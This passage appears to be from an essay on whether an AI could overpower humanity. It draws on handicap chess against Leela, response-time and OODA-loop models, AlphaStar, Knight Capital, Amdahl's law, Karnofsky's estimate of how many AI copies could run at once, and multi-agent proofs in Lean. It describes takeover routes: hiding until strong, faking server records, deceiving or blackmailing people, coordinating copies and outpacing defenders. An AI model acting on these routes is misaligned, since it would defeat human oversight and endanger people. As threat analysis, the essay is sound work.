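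The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, then built versions for handicap games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, recalls that the project began when a team member known as Naphthalin suggested using "contempt", a setting that makes a program play as if its opponent were weaker than itself. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* adds that Leela trains against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. The resulting program heads for positions in which people make mistakes. It also avoids even exchanges, since being behind by 9 to 8 in material is better than by 5 to 4. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing Leela to playing chess while tired.

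An early post by the project, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put Leela's strength without its queen at about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale in rapid games, which give each player perhaps 15 minutes. titotal, who won nine out of ten games against Stockfish with the same advantage, had a rapid rating of 1600 on the site, so Leela would probably have beaten him without its queen. By December 2025, it took a player close to International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against a queenless Leela in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. The time limits differ, so the change can't all be attributed to better software. Still, Stockfish was already strong at ordinary chess, and Leela's advantage over it was in exploiting human mistakes.

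Top players did little better. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between the engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Nakamura drew the first match, in which he started with an extra queen and each side had about a minute. In blitz he lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook, although he had the first move in eight of the fourteen rook games. He had expected the rook to make more of a difference.

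In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that with three minutes a side, Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games, and only Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, came out ahead, winning 20 to 14 after a losing first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second helped a great deal. Kaufman then announced a challenge with two knights missing and three minutes a side, and expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's class.

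The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves little, since anyone can make silly mistakes in three minutes, and asked for games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. Another participant, Graham Laight, pointed out that Leela cannot win or even draw such games unless the human blunders.

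Laight is almost certainly right, and this makes the results more relevant. With perfect play, the human would win from the starting position. Leela's victories show that a side can know it has a winning position, understand the general method for winning it, and still lose because it makes too many small mistakes.

### How much the clock matters

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an earlier, slower event, held on 29 November 2025, in which Leela played 31 games starting without a rook. The human players had an average rating of 2166 and got 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, a classical time limit. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

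That is 22 points out of 31. By the formula, this score gives a performance rating of 2321, which is 155 above the opposition. In blitz, with the same handicap, Leela had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. That is 44.5 points out of 59, which gives a performance rating of 2909, or 195 above their average.

| | Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Leela's performance |
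|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2166 | 22 of 31 | 2321 |
| Blitz | 2714 | 44.5 of 59 | 2909 |

Since the handicap was the same, Kaufman attributes the difference of about 600 points to the human players' clocks. In a game of 60 moves, the classical limit gives a player two hours, 24 times as long as the five minutes allowed in blitz. If he is right, a grandmaster playing at blitz speed against an equally good grandmaster with classical time would score about 3%. Both would know the same openings, understand the same ideas and be able to explain the game equally well afterwards.

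The comparison has weaknesses. Different people played in the two sets of games, and both sets are small. By the usual statistical estimate, chance alone could move the difference by about 140 points either way. Twelve of the 17 people who received rook odds in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their official ratings. If these players were underrated, Leela performed better than 2321 and the true difference is smaller.

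Leela also does better against stronger opponents. It accepts early draws if the opening goes badly, and weaker players are happy to take them while stronger ones play on. In the 17 Jerusalem games against titled players, its performance rating was 2417. That figure reduces the difference to about 490 points, close to the 500 that Kaufman gives as the standard estimate for ordinary chess. At 500 points, the faster player would still be expected to score only about 5%.

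Other slow games also suggest that time helps. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela at a classical time limit with an extra knight. Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz with the same handicap. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left. Kaufman now estimates that in classical chess an International Master rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight.

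More time doesn't make the games easy. Kaufman checked the Jerusalem players' moves with Stockfish and found that nobody won with an accuracy below 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage little by little until its opponent made a serious error that brought the game close, and then won as the opponent made further small errors. The five people who beat it simplified the position into a winning endgame, much as titotal did against Stockfish.

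People can use the clock against each other in the same way. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes a world championship game in which Javokhir Sindarov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13. The complications endangered Gukesh D's king and put him under time pressure. Gukesh blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later.

### How far the comparison with chess goes

In chess, both players see the whole board, neither can change the rules, and both know they are playing. titotal grants that real conflicts add secret information, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies, and thinks that all of these favour the more intelligent side. One of his readers adds that an AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. titotal's hopeful case depends on people discovering a rogue AI early, but the AI's intelligence would also help it avoid discovery.

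The starting positions also differ, in people's favor. An AI that people caught early would depend on them for electricity and for the machines it ran on, and the world's armies would be free to act against it. titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its server farm. No one knows how many extra pieces in chess this advantage would equal, but with a large enough advantage even a beginner can beat an engine. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about fifteen ordinary games in his life, played Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. He won after about nine games, by exchanging pieces and keeping the rest defended.

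Defenders may also not need to win. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo posted three blitz games against Leela playing without a rook, all of them draws. He locked the pawns together so that nothing could get through, then moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela searched for a way in. One of the games lasted 125 moves. A draw is a modest result for a player with an extra rook, but it might be all that humanity needed. However, the rules of chess declare a draw when a position keeps repeating. Outside chess, an opponent could keep looking for a way in, or build a new weapon while it waited.

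Leela had advantages that an AI attacking people might lack. The handicap programs had played over a million games by December 2025, and their developers could study the losses and try again. An AI that openly attacked people and failed might get no second attempt. It could practise against simulated people, as Leela does against Maia, but governments and armies would be much harder to simulate accurately than a chess player. People would have even less practice. Xiong said his many earlier games against the queenless Leela had helped him win, but humanity has no past conflicts with a superintelligence to study.

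Unlike correspondence players, the players in these matches also had no engine to advise them. On the other hand, a chess player controls every piece on their side, while humanity's resources belong to thousands of governments, companies and armed forces, which may not agree that a conflict has begun. Kaufman's estimates for the knight also suggest that even a united humanity would benefit from its advantage only to the extent that it knew how to use it.

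These results show that intelligence doesn't win from every starting position, so a superintelligence with few resources could lose to people who noticed it and acted competently. But holding most of the resources isn't enough to keep people safe, because masters regularly lose to engines even when they start with an extra rook. An advantage that is large enough against one program can also be too small against the next, even if the next is no better at ordinary chess, as the change from Stockfish to Leela showed.

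Humanity's lead in resources could also shrink without any conflict. People may give AI systems control of factories, computer networks or weapons because the systems are useful, which would be like giving a chess engine back some of the pieces it started without. The remaining lead would help most if people had time to think about how to use it. For example, Nakamura had an extra rook but only three minutes on his clock, and he lost by five points.

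## Speed and the time it takes to respond

Chess players take turns, so a grandmaster who is short of time may play worse but still gets to answer every move. In most other conflicts, neither side has to wait for the other, so a fast opponent may make dozens of moves before a slow one has answered the first.

### A model of response time

A defender has to detect a move, understand it, decide what to do about it and then act. If these steps follow one another, the defender's response time R is their sum:

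R = time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

An attacker who makes a move every m hours will make R/m moves before the first answer takes effect.

Suppose an AI has broken into a power company's computers and takes a new action every 20 minutes, such as copying a password or taking over another machine. The staff notice after an hour. They need 8 hours to work out what the intruder is doing, 24 hours to get agreement to shut down part of the network, and 3 hours to do it. The total is 1 + 8 + 24 + 3 = 36 hours, enough time for the AI to take 108 actions. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare ways of reducing the delay.

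| Change | Response time | Unanswered moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 hours | 108 |
| Staff understand the intrusion instantly | 28 hours | 84 |
| Staff may shut the network down without asking | 12 hours | 36 |
| Both | 4 hours | 12 |
| Intruder needs a week for each move | 36 hours | Less than 1 |

In this example, 84 moves would go unanswered even if people understood them instantly, which is far more than Deutsch claims. Letting people act without asking permission would reduce the number of unanswered moves by three times as much as instant understanding would.

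Organisations can respond quickly when they have decided in advance what to do. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. A new kind of attack would force the company to work out a new response, and companies and governments usually think more slowly than the people in them.

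Hiring more staff wouldn't remove the delay. Ten teams could study ten moves at once, but each answer would still arrive 36 hours after the move that prompted it. Overlapping the steps would help more, as when armies keep observing and planning while they act. If all four steps overlapped completely, the response would take 24 hours, the length of the slowest step, and the intruder would make 72 moves in that time.

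An intruder can make many unanswered moves and still lose. If it needs 500 moves to do serious damage, 108 are not enough. Some responses also work even if nobody has understood its last hundred moves. For example, cutting the power to the company's computers stops the intruder, as long as it hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

### Boyd's decision loop

The best-known version of this idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. As an instructor, he had a standing bet of $40 that he could get into a firing position behind any other pilot within 40 seconds, and he never lost. After retiring in 1975, he read military history and turned his conclusions into a long set of lectures. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of the slides, divides what each side does into observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as the OODA loop. Orientation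 means making sense of what was observed, so the four parts closely match the steps in the model.

Boyd advised fighting at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. Richards (2017) describes this in *The Essence of Strategy* as changing the situation faster than the other side can figure you out, and then changing it again. Boyd saw this pattern in jet combat over Korea, in Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and in Israel's raid on Entebbe airport in 1976.

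The model above treats the time needed for understanding as fixed, but Boyd thought a fast attacker could lengthen it. His aim was to shorten one's own time and lengthen the adversary's. People who face one threatening change after another cannot form an accurate picture of events before the facts change again. In the power company, the intruder makes 24 moves while the staff are working out the first one. Even if their explanation is correct, it is eight hours out of date when they finish it.

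Speed doesn't always win, because a defender with large enough reserves can survive many unanswered moves. Richards reproduces Boyd's list of blitzkrieg campaigns, fast armoured offensives of the kind Germany used in 1940. Twelve succeeded and five failed. The failures included the German campaign in Russia in the winter of 1941–42. The Soviet Union had lost a huge area by then, but it still had land, soldiers and factories behind the front.

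INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, published a warning against reducing Boyd's work to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, distinguishes raw speed from the quickness he came to value. In its hypothetical example, one side has worked out how its opponent thinks and prepares a deception to exploit this. On that view, knowing the opponent well can matter as much as reacting fast, and people and an AI might each gain from studying the other.

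### Simple ideas carried out quickly

In some contests, the loser can understand the winning method completely and still lose because the winner is faster. A robot at the University of Tokyo wins every round of rock-paper-scissors because it sees its opponent's choice in time to counter it. Choosing at random protects a player only against opponents that cannot do this.

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) explains how a robot hand wins at rock-paper-scissors. A camera checks the player's hand every 2 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). A program finds a fingertip, scans a line beside it and counts the changes between black and white to tell whether the hand is forming rock, paper or scissors. The robot's hand starts moving about 30 milliseconds after the player's and needs at most another 30 to make the winning shape. The player takes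 about 60 milliseconds, so both hands finish at almost the same time and the player doesn't notice the delay.

A child could understand this trick, but understanding it helps only before the game, when a player who knows about the camera can insist that both sides write down their choices first. Once the player's hand is in front of the camera, it is too late to use that knowledge.

#### AlphaStar

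StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in five games each. DeepMind had limited the program's speed. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, it took 350 milliseconds to act on what it perceived, and it averaged 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Many spectators still thought it had won through inhuman speed.

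*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compares what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's peak over five seconds was 495 actions a minute and MaNa's was 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where nearly every action moved a unit or aimed an attack.

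In games between human professionals, Korzekwa found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he was not confident that anyone exceeded 450 without adding actions just to raise the count. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. It used this speed for tactics that professionals know well, such as concentrating fire on the weakest enemy units. Korzekwa concluded that speed probably decided the games, though he thought this was harder to prove than the critics supposed. In January 2019, MaNa exploited an obvious flaw in unit management to beat another version of AlphaStar, which had to move its view around the map as a person does.

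DeepMind then imposed a stricter limit on AlphaStar of about 22 actions in any five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version still ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, although its peak speeds were well below those of humans. So it didn't need superhuman speed to beat nearly everyone.

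The team also trained versions with different limits and compared their Elo ratings on a single map.

| Limit on actions, relative to the normal one | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1145 |
| 25% | 1419 |
| 50% | 1536 |
| 100% | 1540 |
| 200% | 1411 |
| No limit | 1392 |

By the Elo formula, the version limited to a tenth of the normal rate would score about 9% against the normal version. Halving the rate made almost no difference. Removing the limit made the program worse, and Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it spent its training on fine control of its units and learned less about strategy. These results suggest that being a little slower than an opponent may matter very little, while being ten times slower can mean losing most games.

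Game developers sometimes cap a program's speed because, as *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) notes, players tend to consider superhuman action rates unfair. An AI in a real conflict would have no reason to accept a cap.

#### Racing drones

Drone racing is a later example from the physical world. In a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, a drone controlled by an AI system from Delft University of Technology beat three human former world champions (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). The system, MonoRace, uses one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, without GPS, and a small neural network sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second (张, 2026, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). The organisers supplied the drone and designed the course, so the team had to adapt to unfamiliar equipment.

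The drone reached 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed it travels less than 6 centimetres between commands, but about 5.6 metres in the fifth of a second that a person typically needs to react to something unexpected. Good pilots reduce this disadvantage by anticipating what comes next. They know the machine's aim is to get through the gates as fast as possible, but they still have to fly faster than it does to win. A 2026 race in the United States had no human pilots. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that every team there used the same type of drone, with one camera and no GPS.

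#### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its own software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old program, which the new orders accidentally activated. The old program could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders.

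The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Knight had several chances to respond. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old program, but these were not designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw that an account was filling with unwanted shares. They couldn't quickly tell why, because the account held shares from several sources. The technical staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

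Knight's staff could have limited the loss without understanding its cause by disconnecting the system from the market, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do that. They did more harm by acting on a wrong explanation than they would have by admitting ignorance and switching everything off. Unlike the faulty program, an intelligent opponent would have been trying to win, and could have hidden its trades or interfered with the repair.

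### How fast people and models think

*Superintelligence 5* repeats Bostrom's estimate that computer components can be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because the brain performs a vast number of operations at once and a program may need many more steps to reach the same conclusion.

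A language model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 19 times as fast as the average adult reads. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the model writes about 4,500 words a minute. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to the psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 analysis of 190 studies.

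Models can run much faster on specialized hardware. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model producing over 2,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That is about 112,500 words a minute, or 470 times human reading speed. Someone reading for eight hours a day would need 59 days to read what the model could write in an hour. Much more capable models have appeared since, and a large model can be slower than a small one on the same hardware, so this figure doesn't show how fast the best models of 2026 think.

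Human thinking is harder to time than reading. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people process about ten bits of information a second in tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube. A typist reaches that rate at about 120 words a minute. The model on Cerebras chips is over 900 times faster than that typist.

But a model can write quickly without thinking well, and it may write thousands of words on a problem that a person solves at a glance. Finished work is a better measure. In one example from the Google DeepMind report, AI moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. That is about 25 lines a minute, day and night, although some of this pace may come from several copies working at once.

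### A story about being the fast side

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* makes humanity the fast side to help readers imagine a mind that is a thousand times faster than a human one at everything.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and people as intelligent as Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second. People realise that the flashes form a picture, which takes a month and a half to arrive. They have ten years to study it before the next one comes. By the third picture, they have a good theory of how objects move in the five-dimensional space the pictures show.

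The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens, and our universe is probably a simulation on their computer. People study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid and persuade the aliens to give them access to the alien internet. They break into computers, order molecules from laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better machines. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from when the aliens began speaking to humanity.

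That is a speed ratio of about 60 billion. Bostrom's example of writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon requires a ratio of only ten thousand, so the story is little guide to what a realistic speed advantage would achieve. The people in it are also smarter than the aliens, not just faster. Yudkowsky's stated moral is more about intelligence than speed. He argues that a good enough mind could learn far more from a little evidence than people expect, and might consider general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple.

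Speed is still essential to the plot. The aliens could perhaps have followed the plan if someone had patiently explained it, but they had three days and didn't know anything was happening.

The people in the story also have trouble acting in the aliens' world. They wait a million years to learn how to send a reply. After that, they avoid further delay by running simulations instead of real experiments and by using laboratories the aliens have already built. Critics of the fear of fast AI doubt that a real machine could avoid delay in these ways.

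### The parts of a plan that don't speed up

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In a 2008 essay, he argued that no amount of thinking would reveal how cells age. Somebody has to do experiments on living cells, he argued, and those experiments can go no faster than the cells grow.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, apply similar reasoning to institutions and expect companies and hospitals to adopt AI slowly, however capable it is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of the objection. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists things that would hold back even a very intelligent AI, including slow experiments, missing data and human rules, but he still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

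A formula from computer design shows how much the slow parts matter. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has limited value if the rest takes as long as before. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a plan takes 100 days at human speed, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of building things. If the thinking runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, and the whole plan takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 10 days of building, so this plan could never become more than 10 times faster.

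| Share of the plan that is thinking | Overall gain if thinking is 100 times faster | Overall gain if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 909 |

Amodei forecasts a speedup of about ten times, which is the most one would expect if a tenth of the work in biology could not be sped up at all. The formula also explains why instant understanding helped the power company so little. Understanding took 8 of the 36 hours in its response, so removing that step made the response only about 1.3 times faster (36/28).

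This objection is strong against any plan that needs new factories or long experiments. If an attacker needs a week for each move, a defender who can respond within 36 hours can answer each one before the next arrives. But a fast response only helps if the defender notices the slow work and recognises it as hostile. In the 100-day example, people get at most 10 days' warning, because the thinking happens out of sight. They may get no warning if the construction looks like ordinary business, as the order for molecules did in Yudkowsky's story.

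### Which plans are mostly thinking

An attacker can do nearly all the work of breaking into computers, moving money, trading shares or forging documents at electronic speed. Persuading people is slower, since they take time to read and reply, but one program can write to many of them at once. At the other extreme, a chip factory takes years to build, and an army needs time to move, however quickly someone plans its route. Developing a new drug is also slow, because patients have to take it before anyone knows whether it works.

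Many plans use things other people have already built. Constructing a thousand drones takes months, while taking over a thousand existing ones through a network might take minutes. Knight's software could lose money so quickly because the firm had spent years building its connections to the exchanges. The share of a plan that is pure thinking therefore depends on what the attacker can already control, and it grows as people connect more factories, vehicles and weapons to computer networks.

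Slow institutions are an uncertain protection too. They would delay an AI that needed a permit, a bank loan or a government's approval, but they also delay the defenders. At the power company, getting agreement took two-thirds of the response time. Software has a similar problem, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it finds one, while its victims have to wait for a fix and then install it. An AI with several plans to choose from would have good reason to choose one in which only its opponents needed permission.

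## Many copies and how well they coordinate

An AI no faster or cleverer than a person could still be a dangerous opponent if enough copies of it worked together. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Bostrom and others had worried about a machine far better than any human at invention and persuasion, but Karnofsky assumes only an AI that can do whatever a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. He leaves aside why such AIs might turn on people and asks whether they would win if they did so together.

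### Karnofsky's formula

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so a company that has just trained one has the means to run a great many copies. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations that the training took, r the number that one copy performs each second, and T the number of seconds in a year. The same amount of computing could then run

N = C / (r × T)

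copies for a year. Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, with C = 10³⁰ and r = 10¹⁴. He adapted both figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing such an AI would need. Dividing C by r gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so N is a little over 300 million.

That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could grow to billions by earning money to rent more hardware or by finding ways to run on less computing power.

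People could try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects companies to have put AI systems throughout the economy by then. The AIs could pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could also stay on a company's servers and fake records so that the servers appeared to be doing the company's work.

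Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, and their systems would hold one another in check. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new weapons, but that it fails if AIs everywhere have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. In that case, all that matters is how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with humanity's. He expects some warning signs, such as AIs that people catch stealing or exploiting security flaws. But he points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

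Both replies work only if AIs working for rival owners would act as one side. If they wouldn't, 300 million copies are a workforce divided among competing employers. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how well AIs coordinate, and with whom, as on how many there are.

### The estimate with recent figures

Karnofsky's formula counts one running copy as one worker. Reasoning models have made that questionable, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers often run several attempts at a hard problem and keep the best. If it takes k streams of text to match one worker, the formula becomes N = C / (k × r × T).

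The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A language model performs roughly two operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that it uses to produce a token. Companies rarely publish parameter counts for their best models, but a model that used 100 billion parameters and wrote 100 tokens a second would need about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second.

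| | Operations to train | Operations per second for one worker | Workers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's AI of about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| 2025 model, one stream per worker | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 800,000 |
| 2025 model, ten streams per worker | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 80,000 |

Eighty thousand workers would make a large company, but they would hardly rival human civilisation. The estimate is lower than Karnofsky's mostly because he assumes a training run 2,000 times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four or five times a year, and at that pace training runs would reach the size Karnofsky assumes in about five years. But bigger models tend to need more computing power to run, so the number of copies would grow more slowly than the training runs.

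The estimate could be too high or too low. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model, which would reduce the number of workers. But a copy can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee, and the big AI companies own far more hardware than a single training run uses. The choice of k matters even more, and k varies enormously with the task.

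### What copying provides

A firm that runs AI can start a thousand copies of its best model in minutes, while finding a second engineer as good as its best one may take years. Each copy begins with everything the model learned in training.

However, the copies don't automatically share what they learn afterwards. If one discovers that a method fails, the others will not know until it writes this down and they read it. Each copy can also keep only a limited amount of text in view, so it may lose track of its own earlier work on a long project.

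More copies also mean more possible misunderstandings. A group of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand. Fred Brooks, who managed a late operating system project at IBM, concluded in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn what the others are doing, and the others have to stop work to explain it.

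Some steps also have to be done in order, which limits the gain from adding workers, much as Amdahl's law limits the gain from making them faster. Two large mathematical projects in 2026 tested how far groups of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) can overcome these limits.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a gap in it, and Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. The proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

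Mathematicians accept that proof, but until 2026 nobody had formalised it, that is, rewritten it so that a computer can check every step. Most such projects now use the programming language Lean, in which an author has to spell out steps that a human reader would supply without noticing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort to formalise the proof since 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete version, which dozens of agents running Claude had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematics library.

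The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform that solved the problem. Prove2Me keeps a graph of all the theorems in the project, with arrows from each theorem to the ones its proof uses. Agents can look at the graph to see what still needs proving. Prove2Me also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so that agents can find and reuse results.

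The graph lets agents work on different parts of a chain at the same time. One agent can prove that theorem A follows from B while a second proves that B follows from C and a third proves C. A is proved as soon as all three finish. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, describes this happening on a large scale. At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, which completed the rest of the proof within seconds, including two of its deepest parts.

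Few other kinds of work allow this. A builder cannot put on a roof and assume that somebody else will build the walls later.

Working this way is risky even in mathematics, because if C is false, deriving B from it is wasted effort. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, but they made mistakes too. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma because it had argued about one case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. All the agents ran the same model, but they didn't all make the same error, presumably because they had done different work before seeing the statement.

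The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took over a step that the group had expected to take weeks and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written days earlier already contained the hard part.

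People gave the agents a one-line statement of the goal and occasional remarks about priorities. Earlier human work contributed more, because the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and built on a library that mathematicians had spent years writing.

### Buzzard's assessment and the cost

Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a statement to Anthropic. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, he congratulated the company on completing a 20-year-old challenge to have computers check a well-known list of 100 theorems. He also noted that the agents had used a 1995 account of the proof, not the more modern one he had been formalising.

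He was less impressed by it as mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right, and he wrote that the new version "adds nothing" to the literature it follows. He was struck that agents had formalised thousands of pages of that literature in 11 days, when he had a £1 million grant to spend five years on his own project.

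Buzzard was convinced without reading all 13 million lines. He compiled the code, ran a standard checking program on it, and had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected these roughly one hundred lines himself for signs of cheating.

The agents produced about six billion tokens. The Next Web calculates that this would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model, though Anthropic would pay less to run its own model. If "dozens" means about 50 agents, that is roughly $550 a day per agent, or $200,000 a year. At that price, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost $60 trillion a year, about half of world economic output.

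But each agent did far more than one person's work. China Science Daily reports that 15 people took six years to formalise an earlier landmark, the Feit–Thompson theorem, which comes to at most 90 years of work. The 50 agents needed a year and a half between them. If people would have needed 90 years of work for Fermat too, each agent did the work of 60 people, and a year's worth of human work cost about $3,300. In the revised formula, k would then be 1/60 instead of 10, and the 2025 model would supply 48 million workers instead of 80,000.

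That figure can't be applied to work in general, because formalisation suits AI agents unusually well. Lean checks immediately and without error whether a proof is correct. A general planning a campaign, or an AI planning to defeat people, can't split the plan into thousands of pieces and reliably check each one. The theorem also stayed the same throughout the 11 days, whereas an opponent would change its behaviour as soon as it noticed something.

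In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that Anthropic soon reproduced the proof with a larger team of 1,000 agents, using general tools and a shared database. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time of the first run. If the first run had 50 agents, this one had 20 times as many, and the total agent-hours more than doubled, from about 13,000 to 30,000. The comparison is rough because the model and the tools had also changed, but the result is what one would expect if extra agents help a good deal and each helps less than the last.

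### The classification of finite simple groups

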